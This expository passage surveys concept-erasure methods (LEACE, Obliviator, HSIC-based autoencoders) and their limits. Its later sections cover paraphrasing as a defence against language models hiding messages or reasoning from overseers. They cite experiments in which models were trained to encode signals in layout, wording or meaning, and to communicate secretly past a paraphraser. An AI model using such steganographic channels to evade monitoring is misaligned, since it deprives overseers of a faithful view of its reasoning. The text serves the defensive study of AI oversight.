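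If the classifier has only two possible answers, the protection carries over, assuming for simplicity that the models output only two levels of confidence. A second linear model that takes the first one's yes-or-no answer as input is equivalent to a single linear rule on the embedding, so it can't learn anything about the attribute that a direct linear probe couldn't.

This argument fails when there are more than two answers. A standard classifier computes a linear score for each answer and returns the answer with the highest score. The boundary between any two answers is linear, but picking the highest of several scores is not. In the example of matching signs, a classifier with four answers could use the weights (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1). The point (+1, −1) gets scores of 0, −2, 0 and 2, so the classifier returns the fourth answer. Each of the four points gets a different answer,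 so a linear model given only the answer can recover the attribute perfectly.

To test this on real data, Ravfogel and colleagues linearly erased gender from BERT embeddings of biographies, until linear probes did at most two percentage points better than guessing the more common gender. They then trained two classifiers together. The first assigned each erased embedding one of several labels, and the second predicted gender from that label alone. Four to eight labels were enough to recover almost all the information about gender. The first classifier was trained to reveal gender rather than to predict professions, so the result shows what a determined adversary could do. Ordinary classifiers trained to choose between two professions leaked much less information about gender.

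However, even ordinary training can bring back some of the bias. Belrose and colleagues measured how much more often a classifier recognised the correct profession for one gender than for the other. Erasure with LEACE reduced this gap, averaged over professions, from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the profession classifier on the erased embeddings, accuracy rose from 77.3% to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158.

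The theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns averages over the whole dataset, while the gap compares men and women within each profession. For example, a coordinate could average +1 for female nurses and −1 for male nurses, but −1 for female surgeons and +1 for male surgeons. If the four groups are the same size, men and women both average zero overall, but anyone who knows the profession can still use the coordinate to predict gender.

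In their work on nullspace projection, Ravfogel and colleagues tried to address this by training each round's classifier on people from a single, randomly chosen profession. The gap for BERT embeddings fell from 0.184 to 0.095, while accuracy at predicting professions fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) later tested several erasure methods by fitting separate linear probes within each class of the main task. On a dataset of biographies, most of the methods met the overall linear constraint but still had high leakage within the classes.

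## Can erasure be complete, and what does it cost?

Since 2022, researchers have built several erasers meant to stop both linear and nonlinear probes from recovering an attribute. On standard datasets, the best of them reduce the accuracy of nonlinear probes to within a few points of chance, but none has been proven to remove the attribute completely. When the attribute is correlated with what the embeddings are meant to predict, any method that erases it completely must also remove some of the information useful for that prediction.

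### Linear erasure in a kernel space

A nonlinear probe often amounts to a linear probe with extra coordinates, such as the x² that let logistic regression tell the narrow group from the wide one. One could therefore add many such coordinates to each embedding and then erase the attribute linearly from the enlarged vector. A kernel makes this practical because it is a formula that gives the similarity of two embeddings in the enlarged space without writing out the coordinates, of which there may be infinitely many. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues used kernels this way in 2022.

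The attribute can survive because the coordinates carry overlapping information. In the enlarged vector (x, x²), both groups have an average x of 0, but their averages for x² are 1 and 9. LEACE therefore sets x² to its overall average, 5, for everyone and leaves x unchanged. No linear probe on the edited vector can achieve a lower average loss than a constant prediction. But anyone can square x to recover x², and the two-sided rule is then right 74.2% of the time, the same as before the edit.

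Akbari and colleagues explain that linear erasure in a kernel space guards against adversaries that are linear in that space, but an adversary that applies a further nonlinear function to the edited coordinates may still succeed. The method would guarantee independence only if the enlarged vectors were roughly normally distributed, because zero covariance would then imply independence.

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, ran into this problem with chest X-rays. They took embeddings from a network trained to detect fluid in the lungs and tried to remove information about the patient's sex. In three of their attempts, they expanded the embeddings with random Fourier features, a finite list of coordinates that approximates a kernel, and then applied LEACE. Linear probes did little better than chance. Nonlinear probes, given a random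 man and woman, still ranked the pair correctly 83.1% to 90.5% of the time (a measure called AUROC, for which chance is 50%). Without erasure, the figure was 96.1%.

### Spreading, projecting and matching

Other methods try more directly to make the groups overlap. FaRM (Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, 2022) uses the rate-distortion function, which measures how many bits it takes to describe a set of vectors to a given precision. The number rises as the vectors spread out. Training raises this number for each group, so that every group's embeddings fill the available space and the groups become harder to tell apart. KRaM (2023) is a kernel-based version.

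Gradient-projection methods extend nullspace projection to neural networks. They train a network to predict the attribute, find the direction in which changing each embedding would alter the prediction fastest, and move the embedding along it until the network gives each value of the attribute equal probability. This direction is the same for every embedding with a linear probe, but varies between embeddings with a nonlinear one. Each round targets only the signal that the current network detects, so a new network may detect more.

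Saillenfest and Lemberger's approach, known as density matching, aims to make the groups' whole distributions coincide. When Parikh and colleagues tried it on the X-rays, nonlinear probes still predicted sex with an AUROC of 83.4% to 87.6%.

An adversary who knows the formula for an edit may be able to reverse it. Simai and colleagues tested an edit that matches the means and covariances of two groups, in this case the internal states of the language model Qwen2.5-7B on toxic and non-toxic prompts. New probes classified 86.8% of prompts correctly from the original states and 71.3% from the edited ones. After the researchers reversed the edit, accuracy rose to 84.9%.

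### Measuring dependence

Training an embedding to be independent of an attribute requires a measure of dependence to minimize. Mutual information is hard to estimate, so both Akbari's team and Simai's use the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). In effect, HSIC sums the squared covariances between the attribute and every smooth function of the embedding that a chosen kernel can express. With a rich enough kernel, such as the Gaussian, HSIC is zero exactly when the embedding and the attribute are independent.

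For a sample of n people, the usual estimate is

HSIC = (1/n²) trace(KHLH)

K is a table with a row and a column for each person, and each cell gives the similarity of two people's embeddings. L is the same kind of table for the attribute, with a 1 where two people belong to the same group and a 0 where they don't. H subtracts averages so that the rows and columns of each table sum to zero. The trace is the sum of the products of matching cells in the two centred tables. It is large when people in the same group have more similar embeddings than people in different groups.

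The example of matching signs shows why the kernel matters. One group contains the points (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), and the other contains (+1, −1) and (−1, +1). If similarity is the ordinary dot product, its average is 0 both within and between groups, so HSIC is zero. Logistic regression also failed to detect the attribute. With the Gaussian kernel exp(−d²/4), where d is the distance between two points, the average similarity is 0.57 within groups, counting each point's similarity to itself, and 0.37 between them. HSIC is a quarter of the difference, about 0.05, so this kernel detects the attribute.

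A small HSIC does not guarantee that little information remains. Dividing all the coordinates in this example by ten moves the points closer together and lowers HSIC to about 0.00001, but the signs still identify the group every time. Simai and colleagues prove that two pairs of variables can have the same HSIC and different mutual information. Both teams normalise the embeddings before computing HSIC so that an eraser cannot lower it merely by shrinking its output.

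### Obliviator

Earlier kernel methods applied a nonlinear map and then erased the concept. Akbari and colleagues instead train their method, Obliviator, by penalising any dependence on the concept that a nonlinear map can reveal after erasure, since an adversary would look for that dependence. No formula solves this directly, so the method repeats two steps.

In the first step, a small neural network turns each embedding into a new one. Training lowers the HSIC between the new embedding and the attribute. To preserve other information, it also raises the HSIC between the new embedding and each of the original embedding, the embedding from the previous round and, if available, the labels for the main task.

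HSIC combines many patterns into one total, so training may lose a faint but useful pattern in exchange for a small gain elsewhere. The second step makes such patterns easier to preserve by searching for functions of the new embedding that covary as strongly as possible with the things worth keeping, while having zero covariance with the attribute in the kernel space. This is an eigenvalue problem, which standard software can solve exactly. The values of the chosen functions become the input for the next round. When the researchers left out the second step and trained a single network once, accuracy at predicting gender fell at first, then levelled off and oscillated above chance.

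They tested Obliviator on BERT embeddings of biographies, labelled by gender and profession, and of two sets of tweets, labelled by race. For each eraser, they ran ten attacks and reported the most accurate. Three used a neural network with two hidden layers, starting from different random weights, and seven used a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel at different settings. Obliviator reduced the best attack's accuracy to about chance on all three datasets. The table shows how far above chance it remained with the best earlier method.

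| Dataset | BERT fine-tuned for the task, task labels used in erasure | BERT unchanged, no task labels |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets, mentions | 12 points | 12 points |
| Tweets, sentiment | 13 points | 9 points |
| Biographies | 14 points | 8 points |

One case shows why the researchers used more than one kind of attack. After erasure by a single large network, without the two-step loop, the neural-network attacks on gender did no better than chance, but a support vector machine was right about 80% of the time. The researchers then reduced the number of dimensions and retrained the neural networks, which then matched the support vector machine. The erasure had left the gender information in a form that was difficult for the networks to learn.

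After full erasure with Obliviator, a neural network with five hidden layers predicted gender little better than chance, even on its own training examples. A flexible network can usually memorise some of its training data, so this suggests that the two genders' embeddings overlapped. It isn't proof, and Akbari and colleagues say that a theoretical guarantee of optimal nonlinear erasure remains an open problem.

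The last few percentage points of accuracy take the longest to remove. With unchanged BERT embeddings of biographies and no task labels, Obliviator took 22 seconds to lower the accuracy of gender prediction from 99.4% to 70%. Lowering it from 60% to chance (53.7%) took another 324 seconds.

### Rebuilding the input

Simai and colleagues also use HSIC to remove the attribute, but they preserve everything else with an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder turns the embedding X into a vector Z of 512 numbers. The decoder tries to rebuild X from Z and the attribute C. Training minimises

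average squared error in rebuilding X + λ × HSIC(Z, C)

where λ sets the importance of erasure. The decoder receives C separately, so the encoder has no need to store it in Z. If the encoder leaves out anything else, the reconstruction gets worse. The method needs no labels for the main task.

The accompanying theorem treats X as the result of combining the attribute C with all the other content, U. It assumes that different combinations always give different embeddings, and that U is independent of C. If the decoder then rebuilds X perfectly and Z is independent of C,

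I(X;Z) = H(X|C) = H(U)

Here H is entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify something, and H(X|C) is the average number still needed to specify X once C is known. For example, if an embedding consists of one bit for gender and two unrelated bits, Z holds exactly the two unrelated bits.

The proof is short. Z is computed from X, so C tells us nothing more about Z once X is known, and I(X;Z) equals the information that X and C together give about Z. That splits into two parts:

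I(X;Z) = I(C;Z) + I(X;Z|C) = 0 + H(X|C) − H(X|Z,C)

The zero appears because Z and C are independent. The last term is also zero if Z and C are enough to rebuild X. In that case, no other vector computed from X and independent of C can hold more information about X than Z does, because the last term is never negative. Given C, X and U determine each other, so H(X|C) equals H(U).

Under these conditions, then, complete erasure need not destroy anything else.

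The condition that U is independent of C is unrealistic for much real data. In biographies, for instance, profession is part of the content and is related to gender. Simai and colleagues examined this with artificial data in which only one of U's three coordinates was related to the attribute, and they varied the strength of that relation from none to complete dependence. The erasure still worked, as a nonlinear probe for the attribute stayed near chance throughout, but it also removed some of the content. The two unrelated coordinates remained almost perfectly recoverable from Z, while the related one became harder to recover as the relation grew stronger.

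On real biographies, the autoencoder preserved much more information about profession than Obliviator did. The table gives the accuracy of the profession probes when the gender probe's accuracy was about 56% for BERT and 57% for DeepSeek, a larger language model.

| | BERT | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 80.5% | 84.8% |
| Autoencoder | about 74% | 76.3% |
| Obliviator | about 56% without profession labels, 61% with them | roughly 50% to 70% |

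These figures for Obliviator are less favourable than the description by Akbari and colleagues, who developed it. They report only a mild loss of accuracy on DeepSeek when the method uses profession labels, and they infer that the loss depends on how a particular model entangles gender and profession, as well as on how the two are related in the world. Simai and colleagues' new comparison has its own bias, because they trained each configuration five times and reported the run with the best balance of erasure and usefulness.

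Their main attack was a neural network with five hidden layers, but they also tried three other kinds of probe on the erased embeddings.

| | Gender, biographies | Race, tweets (mentions) | Race, tweets (sentiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the larger group | 53.7% | 50.1% | 63.1% |
| Neural network, four hidden layers | 55.6% | 52.9% | 64.1% |
| Support vector machine | 54.3% | 56.0% | 63.8% |
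| Nearest neighbours | 56.8% | 57.3% | 62.4% |

For gender, the probes were 0.6 to 3.1 points above the majority rate. On the mentions dataset, the gap reached about 7 points, and the best attack was nearest neighbours, a simple method that gives each tweet the most common label among the tweets with the most similar embeddings. An audit that used only the four-layer network would have measured less than 3 points of leakage.

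A statistical test that does not rely on any particular probe found traces of race in the erased embeddings. Simai and colleagues computed HSIC on 20 separate samples of held-out tweets, shuffling the race labels 500 times for each to find the values expected by chance. With 1,000 tweets per sample, the test always detected dependence in the original embeddings but never in the erased ones. With 5,000 tweets, it detected dependence in the erased embeddings in 13 of 20 samples for mentions and 10 of 20 for sentiment, when chance would produce about one. Erasure had cut HSIC by a factor of at least 67, but an adversary with enough data could still detect the remaining signal.

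### Fifty-one attempts on chest X-rays

Parikh and colleagues compared a wider range of methods in their work on oedema. They trained each of 51 configurations once, and in 16 of them, probes for the patient's sex came close enough to chance to meet the criterion for erasure. The table lists these 16, with the AUROC for diagnosing oedema across all the settings tried for each method. Without erasure, the AUROC was 84.0%.

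| Method | Settings that passed | AUROC for oedema | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same output for every patient | 1 of 1 | 50.0% | Useless for diagnosis |
| Penalty on the distance between groups | 1 of 5 | 80.2% to 81.9% | Passed with only two dimensions |
| Penalty on HSIC | 1 of 5 | 77.4% to 81.8% | Passed with only two dimensions |
| Several adversaries at once | 1 of 3 | 81.2% to 82.8% | Failed on the development data |
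| Noisy embeddings plus a distance penalty | 3 of 3 | 80.4% to 80.6% | Failed when tested on repeated outputs |
| Obliviator | 3 of 3 | 74.9% to 75.9% | Only one setting kept the loss of AUROC within the set limit |
| Altered diagnostic score, sex not used | 3 of 3 | 82.5% to 82.9% | Underlying embeddings unchanged |
| Altered diagnostic score, sex used | 3 of 3 | 83.6% to 83.7% | Failed when tested on repeated outputs |

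The methods that failed on repeated outputs hid a patient's sex in one output but not across several outputs for the same patient. Six of the sixteen passes concern only the final diagnostic score. Excluding these, the constant output, the noisy embeddings and the configuration that failed on development data leaves five passes, one for each penalty and three for Obliviator.

LEACE on its own left the AUROC for predicting sex at 96%, as high as with no erasure. In separate experiments on the same collection of X-rays, adversarial training left it at about 95%. Differences in how the model diagnosed men and women sometimes shrank anyway because the model had become worse at diagnosis, so a smaller difference is not evidence of erasure.

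This was an exploratory study of one task, and Parikh and colleagues warn against treating its results as general judgments of the methods. But it shows that success on biographies and tweets doesn't guarantee success elsewhere, even for density matching, which researchers designed with nonlinear probes in mind.

### The price of independence

Some of the lost accuracy comes from imperfect methods, but some is unavoidable. Suppose that 30% of group A and 10% of group B have a disease, and that the embeddings are independent of group. Any test that uses only the embeddings must then flag the same share of each group, q. Within a group, the share flagged minus the share who are ill equals the rate of false alarms minus the rate of missed cases. The total error rate e adds those two rates together, so it must be at least as large as the gap between q and the true prevalence:

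e_A + e_B ≥ |q − 0.30| + |q − 0.10| ≥ 0.20

Groups A and B each have 1,000 people, of whom 300 are ill in A and 100 in B. A test that flags 200 people in each group makes at least 100 errors in each. A test that flags 100 in each might be perfect for B, but it must miss at least 200 sick people in A. For any two groups flagged at the same rate, the two error rates sum to at least the difference in prevalence, which is 0.2 here. Incomplete erasure lowers this minimum, to 0.15 if the flagging rates differ by 5 percentage points.

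Actual losses can be much larger than the minimum. Parikh and colleagues used Dutch census records to predict whether people had high-level occupations. In those records, 33% of women and 63% of men did. After they made the embeddings nearly independent of sex, the error rates for women and men summed to 0.70, compared with a minimum of about 0.30.

When an attribute is unrelated to the task, it can be erased with little or no loss of task information. Akbari and colleagues varied the relation between race and sentiment in a set of tweets, then used Obliviator to lower the accuracy of race probes to 55%.

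| Share of happy tweets in African American English, and of sad tweets in Standard American English | Sentiment accuracy before erasure | Sentiment accuracy after erasure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 57.8% |

Akbari and colleagues attribute the growing loss to the skewed samples, which give a biased estimate of the true dependence. But the bound also applies to any population that really has this split. If happy and sad tweets are equally common and the split is 80%, then 80% of the tweets in one dialect are happy, compared with 20% in the other. The error rates must sum to at least 0.60, so even a perfect eraser would leave an average error rate of 30% or more.

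One way to avoid this drawback is to make the embeddings independent of the attribute only among people with the same true outcome. Parikh and colleagues compared this with full independence on the Dutch records, after removing half of the women with high-level occupations to widen the difference between the sexes.

| | No erasure | Independent of sex | Independent of sex within each outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
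| AUROC for occupation | 90% | 71% | 89% |
| AUROC for sex | 77% | 52% | 68% |
| Gap between the sexes in positive predictions | 30 points | 1 point | 27 points |
| Gap between the sexes in error rates, for people with the same outcome | 5 points | 31 points | 3 points |

Full independence equalised the predictions but made the errors much less equal. Independence within each outcome did the reverse, with almost no loss of accuracy. But it left sex fairly easy to predict, because occupation is a clue to sex, so it would not satisfy anyone who wanted to keep sex private.

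Full independence also depends on the population used for erasure. Each group's embeddings are a mixture from people with the outcome and people without it. If the outcome later becomes more common in one group, that group's mixture changes, and the embeddings start to reveal the group again. Parikh and colleagues trained erasers on data where the outcome was equally common in each group, then tested them on data where it wasn't. With full independence, the gap in positive predictions grew from 2 to 19 points, while with independence within each outcome, the gap in error rates went from 5 points to 3.

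The narrower aim can still destroy useful information. If a disease tends to be more severe in men than in women, an eraser that makes men's and women's embeddings indistinguishable must give some severely ill men the same embeddings as women with milder disease. A doctor who relied on those embeddings could not tell which of these patients needed treatment first.

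## How does paraphrasing work against hidden reasoning, and what gets through?

Paraphrasing can remove a hidden message from a text if the message depends on choices that don't affect the meaning, such as layout or wording, because the paraphraser makes those choices again without regard to the message. In tests from 2023, paraphrasing nearly always left fewer than 2 bits of a hidden message in each answer. But in later tests, a mild paraphraser left most planted signals readable, and even a harsh one barely affected signals carried by the meaning.

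### Making the choices afresh

A writer's choices include some that settle the content, such as which facts to mention and which conclusion to draw. Others leave the content alone, such as which of two equally good words to use. Call the content U and the hidden message M. If the paraphraser's text Z depends on the original only through its content, plus random choices of the paraphraser's own, then

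I(M;Z) ≤ I(M;U)

By the data-processing inequality, the new text cannot contain more information about the message than the content does. If the message is independent of the content, the new text contains no information about it, and no reader, however powerful, can recover it. This holds even if the overseer doesn't know the code or whether there is one.

Real paraphrasers copy some of the original's choices. Suppose that a text contains 30 choices between two equally good words, and each choice carries one bit. The paraphraser keeps the original word 20% of the time and otherwise picks one of the two at random. A reader then gets each bit right 60% of the time, because the random pick matches the original in half of the remaining 80% of cases. Each choice now carries only 0.029 bits, so about 0.87 of the 30 bits remain. A second, independent round would cut this to about 0.03 bits. But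 a paraphraser that tends to keep certain features will probably keep them in the second round too.

The inequality also shows where paraphrasing can't help. If the message is in the content, I(M;U) is above zero, and a paraphraser that keeps all the content also keeps the message.

### What the paraphraser must be able to do

The paraphraser must not pass on the hidden message. A copy of the model that wrote the text might use the same code and put the message back, so Roger and Greenblatt propose using a weaker model that overseers trust. In most of their experiments, GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrased the answers of GPT-4, a stronger model.

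But a weaker model may struggle to keep the useful content while changing everything else. Sometimes it understands the text but can't produce a good alternative. If the original explains an abstract idea with an unusual example, a weak paraphraser may be unable to think of another, so it keeps the example and anything that the choice of example conveys. In other cases it doesn't understand the text well enough to know what it can safely change. Swapping two steps in a computer program may be harmless or may break the program, and telling which can take deep knowledge of the whole codebase, so a cautious paraphraser leaves the order as it is.

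Both problems get worse as the gap between the two models grows. If the strongest model that can't use hidden messages falls far behind the model whose text it paraphrases, its paraphrases may lose too much quality to be useful. Roger and Greenblatt suggest that developers could ease the problem by penalising text that is hard to paraphrase, such as an obscure example where a standard one would do.

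This penalty also helps against messages that are easy to notice. If a message is long, some information can get past even a paraphraser that rarely makes mistakes. Suppose a 30-bit message is conspicuous enough that the paraphraser and the intended reader each spot it 90% of the time, independently. The paraphraser deletes the message whenever it spots it, but in 9% of answers the paraphraser misses it and the reader finds it, so an average of 2.7 bits gets through.

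Having GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrite everything GPT-4 produced added only about 5% to the bill at OpenAI's October 2023 prices. But it added about 50% to the waiting time, because GPT-3.5-Turbo was only twice as fast as GPT-4.

Paraphrasing also depends on the reasoning being written as text. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure how many consecutive steps of computation a model can perform without writing natural language. In models with public weights, this number has grown slowly over recent years. Designs that feed a model's internal vectors back into it could raise the number greatly, and a paraphraser would have no access to that part of the reasoning.

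### At deployment and during training

A developer can add the paraphraser after training, when the model's weights no longer change, and then adjust it to whatever the model does. Roger and Greenblatt assume this order. They left out codes that exploit a particular paraphraser's weaknesses, reasoning that a developer could train the paraphraser to fix them.

Using a paraphraser during training has different effects, according to *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025). A frozen paraphraser rewrites the reasoning before the trained model continues or answers. One benefit is that the reasoning should stay intelligible. If the trained model drifts into a private language, the paraphraser will garble it, the answers will get worse, and training will push the model back towards ordinary language.

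The danger is that training also rewards any hidden signal that survives the rewriting. The model then adapts to that one paraphraser, much as the encoders in the 2018 tweet experiments adapted to the classifier they trained against. Schulz cites Mathew and colleagues (2024), who explicitly trained two language models to communicate secretly past a paraphraser and found that the models succeeded with enough training.

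Schulz therefore suggests training without the paraphraser and adding it only at deployment. If training without it produces hidden reasoning anyway, the developer could train with one paraphraser and deploy with another as different as possible, in the hope that the second will disrupt a code that gets past the first. This remains a proposal, and he notes that few such techniques have been tested empirically.

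At deployment, paraphrasing a chain of thought after it is complete is too late to stop the model from using a hidden message while it reasons, because the model can use the message as soon as it has written it. Paraphrasing a few words at a time looks difficult. In a post about their paper, Roger and Greenblatt suggest cutting the reasoning into pieces and paraphrasing each one before passing it to the next model call. The model could still use hidden messages within a piece, but a message would have to survive paraphrasing to reach the next one.

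A model might also notice that someone has rewritten its reasoning, and behave differently because of it. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four open models, using science, general-knowledge and maths questions. The researchers paraphrased the first half of a model's reasoning in half of the cases, warned the model that there might have been changes, and had it continue. The models were mostly not significantly better than chance at judging whether the text had been changed. In a separate test, the researchers told the models that one step of a finished chain of thought had been paraphrased and asked which. On the general-knowledge questions, the models found the right step only a few percent of the time. But none of the models had been trained to spot edits, and the study could not include the leading commercial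 models because their developers don't let outsiders edit the reasoning.

### What survived in 2023

Roger and Greenblatt tested how much hidden information survives paraphrasing. Models at the time could hardly hide reasoning on their own, so the researchers wrote programs to do it, which could call on language models. One program answered a question while hiding a random string of bits in the answer. GPT-3.5-Turbo then paraphrased the answer, and another program tried to recover the bits. The researchers tried six codes, two adapted from watermarks, on 256 open-ended requests and 254 maths questions. GPT-4 judged the answers' quality by comparing them with reference answers.

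Using purpose-built programs was meant to make the test conservative, because they could run long calculations and share a code set in advance, which a model might be unable to do. The test also required only that a message get through, which is easier than reasoning with it. In *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) found that models quickly learned to hide information they had been given, but had much more difficulty learning to carry out a hidden calculation inside a text about something else. Even with worked examples to train on, the calculation took 2.4 to 20 times as much training, and some models never learned it within the limits of the experiment. The exception was a visible task that left the model many arbitrary choices, which made hidden calculation much easier to learn. According to Schulz and colleagues,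 nobody has yet observed such reasoning in a production model.

The 2023 tests compared two kinds of paraphraser. One saw only the answer and had to keep all the information in it. The other also saw the question and had to keep only what was relevant to the question. The second kind removed considerably more hidden information, especially when the hidden message depended on irrelevant remarks. A paraphraser that hasn't seen the question can't tell which remarks are irrelevant, so it has to keep them.

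After paraphrasing, nearly every code carried less than 2 bits per answer. The maths answers were about 750 bytes long, so this is roughly 3 bits per kilobyte. Only the codes that harmed answer quality the most carried more than 1 bit.

Paraphrasing lowered quality by 8% on the open-ended requests, even when the answers contained no hidden message. On the maths questions, it kept almost all of GPT-4's quality advantage over GPT-3.5-Turbo. To test whether the paraphraser was solving the maths problems again and ignoring GPT-4's reasoning, the researchers gave GPT-3.5-Turbo only GPT-4's final answer and had it write new reasoning. The result was worse than a paraphrase.

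Roger and Greenblatt conclude that so little capacity would make hidden reasoning "mostly useless", which is plausible for a long calculation or a detailed plan. In their example, a model can read 100 kilobytes at once. At 2 bits per kilobyte, it would receive at most 200 hidden bits, too few to describe a complicated software attack. They propose setting a separate limit for each threat by measuring how many bits a model needs to carry out the dangerous task when it can communicate openly.

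For some tasks the limit would be very low. In their own experiment with political answers, identifying one of 18 election years took about 4.2 bits, but the model only needed to distinguish liberal users from conservative ones, which takes one bit. Some codes got at least that much past the paraphraser.

### How they estimated the bits

The figure of 2 bits depends on an estimate of capacity, the average amount of information about the hidden message that gets through. Roger and Greenblatt counted how often the second program recovered the entire message. They then assumed that whenever it failed, its output was equally likely to be any of the wrong messages. If messages are n bits long and a fraction f arrive whole, the capacity is

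C = n − f·log₂(1/f) − (1−f)·log₂((2ⁿ−1)/(1−f))

The first term is the length of the message. The other two add up to the uncertainty that remains after decoding. Most of that uncertainty comes from the failures, when any of the 2ⁿ − 1 other messages might be the true one. For example, if 5% of 30-bit messages arrive whole, C is 30 − 0.22 − 28.57, or about 1.2 bits. This is less than 5% of 30 bits, which is 1.5 bits, because the reader doesn't know which decoded messages are correct.

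Because of its assumption about failures, the formula can miss information that gets through. The paraphraser from the earlier example lets a reader recover each of 30 bits with 60% accuracy. All 30 bits will be right only once in about 4.5 million messages, so a test on 256 answers will almost certainly find no complete message, and the formula will give zero. Yet about 0.87 bits of information get through in each answer, and a sender could repeat the same message over many answers until the errors average out.

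The researchers acknowledge that their formula underestimates capacity, and they compared it with two other estimates on the maths questions. One treats every bit as a separate message. It would detect the 0.87 bits, but it has the opposite weakness. When 5% of messages arrive whole and the rest are random, it gives only about 0.05 bits instead of 1.2. The other accounts for how many bits were wrong in each message. It gave the highest figures, but mostly because it overfits. It gave 0.1 bits even for 256 random messages.

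Roger and Greenblatt found that their results depended little on which estimate they used, so the blind spot probably didn't hide much in these tests. But all three estimates measure only what a given decoder recovered. The decoders were fixed programs and prompted models, and none was trained on paraphrased answers. A decoder that had learned how the paraphraser usually rewrites text might have recovered more.

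### Layout, wording and meaning

Anwar and colleagues tested paraphrasing against six planted signals, two each in the layout, wording and meaning of a text. They did this because developers also use paraphrasing to test for hidden reasoning, and that test works only if paraphrasing removes the signal.

In their task, a model summarised a loan application and then, in a separate step, accepted or rejected it based on the summary alone. In the artificial data, the applicant's nationality always predicted the correct decision, while their finances predicted it only about 70% of the time. For each of the six signals, the researchers trained a model to convey nationality in its summaries and to use it when deciding. Every model then made the correct decision 100% of the time.

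The researchers then had the original, untrained version of the same model paraphrase 1,000 new summaries for each signal. The mild paraphraser used instructions adapted from a prompt for maths reasoning. The harsh one's instructions were to keep all the meaning but change anything in the form of the text that might carry a message.

| Signal | Correct decisions after mild paraphrasing | Correct decisions after harsh paraphrasing | Texts whose content the harsh paraphraser damaged |
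|---|---|---|---|
| Layout A | 100% | 61% | 12% |
| Layout B | 96% | 74% | 12% |
| Wording A | 84% | 38% | 24% |
| Wording B | 50% | 52% | 16% |
| Meaning A | 100% | 95% | 19% |
| Meaning B | 100% | 100% | 14% |

The mild paraphraser left five of the six signals readable, with accuracies of 84% to 100%. It seems to have rearranged the text more than rewritten it, since most of its output kept about half or more of its pairs of neighbouring words from the original. The harsh paraphraser replaced most of these pairs and weakened all the signals in layout and wording. The signals in meaning survived almost intact, as the inequality would predict for a paraphraser that keeps the content.

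The lower scores probably exaggerate how much the harsh paraphraser removed. The models had learned to read the signals in original summaries and were not retrained on paraphrased ones, so any trace that survived in a different form would have been unfamiliar to them. For one wording signal, accuracy fell to 38%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Reversing every decision would have given 62% accuracy, so the paraphrased summaries still influenced the decisions systematically.

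A comparison model was trained to judge loans from ordinary summaries, without any of the codes. On the original summaries with signals in their wording, it made the correct decision 73% to 74% of the time, and paraphrasing changed its accuracy by less than 3 percentage points. The models that had learned the codes scored only 38% and 52% after harsh paraphrasing, although they could have done better by using the finances. Their low scores again show that they relied on cues that paraphrasing had changed, but don't show that it had removed those cues. A fairer test would be to retrain them on paraphrased summaries and check whether they beat the comparison model.

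The harsh paraphraser also damaged the content of about 16% of the texts, compared with 3% for the mild one. The same language model wrote the paraphrases and judged them, so these rates are approximate, but some of the errors were clear. In one summary, annual expenses of $18,742 became $18,742 a month, twelve times as much. In another, 12 years in a job became "a decade and a half". Precise figures also became vague descriptions or disappeared.

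Such errors can change decisions. The researchers paraphrased 2,000 summaries that contained no planted signal and gave them to the comparison model. Its overall accuracy fell only from 69% to 66%, but its accuracy on applications it should have rejected fell from 67% to 59%. The paraphraser had blurred the high expenses and other warning signs that justified a rejection. A drop in performance after harsh paraphrasing can therefore come from lost content as well as a lost signal.

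Anwar and colleagues point out that they planted these signals by training models on explicit examples. Signals that develop on their own during training might be less regular and easier to disrupt, so the results show that paraphrasing can fail, but not how often. Loan summaries also leave many choices about what to mention and how to present it. A maths solution leaves fewer, though the choice of which approach to try first could still convey hidden information.

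In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues used a paraphraser to expose a hidden signal instead of destroying it. They trained a model to track a series of coin flips in code words, then trained a small paraphraser to rewrite this reasoning. They rewarded the paraphraser when a trusted model that didn't know the code gained nearly as much from the text as the original model did, and penalised it if the original model's answer changed. The paraphraser learned to replace the code words with "heads" and "tails", which let the trusted model follow the reasoning. A paraphraser trained without the reward left the code words in place.

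## What happens to other signals when text is rewritten?

Rewriting usually weakens a signal without removing it. Researchers can measure this when they know in advance which signal to look for, such as an author's identity, personal facts, watermarks, or traits that one model passes to another through training data. In their tests, attackers retrained on rewritten text could still usually identify the author, and a detector that struggled to find a watermark in a short passage found it in a longer one. Personal facts often survived because they were part of the meaning.

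### Authorship

Writers have habits, such as favourite words and typical sentence lengths, that can identify them even when their text is unsigned. In *Locally Differentially Private Document Generation Using Zero Shot Prompting*, Utpala, Hooker and Chen (2023) tried to hide these habits by having ChatGPT paraphrase about 15,000 IMDB film reviews and 17,000 Yelp business reviews. To test this, they used a version of BERT as the attacker, classifying each review by which of ten people had written it. They trained one attacker on original reviews only and another on paraphrased reviews, which a real attacker could produce by running an author's known writing through the same paraphraser.

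The table gives the attackers' F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1. An attacker scores high only if it finds most of each author's reviews and is usually right when it names that author. Random guessing would score about 0.1.

| | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Paraphrased reviews, attacker trained on originals | about 0.45 | about 0.25 |
| Paraphrased reviews, attacker trained on paraphrases | about 0.89 | about 0.74 |

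On IMDB, the retrained attacker still recovered almost nine-tenths of the leakage after paraphrasing. A test with only the first attacker would have suggested that paraphrasing removed about three-fifths of it. The paraphrases showed whether a review was positive or negative as well as the originals did.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the remaining signal was style and how much was topic. If someone mostly reviews horror films, their paraphrased reviews will still mostly be about horror films, and an attacker can learn that pattern too.

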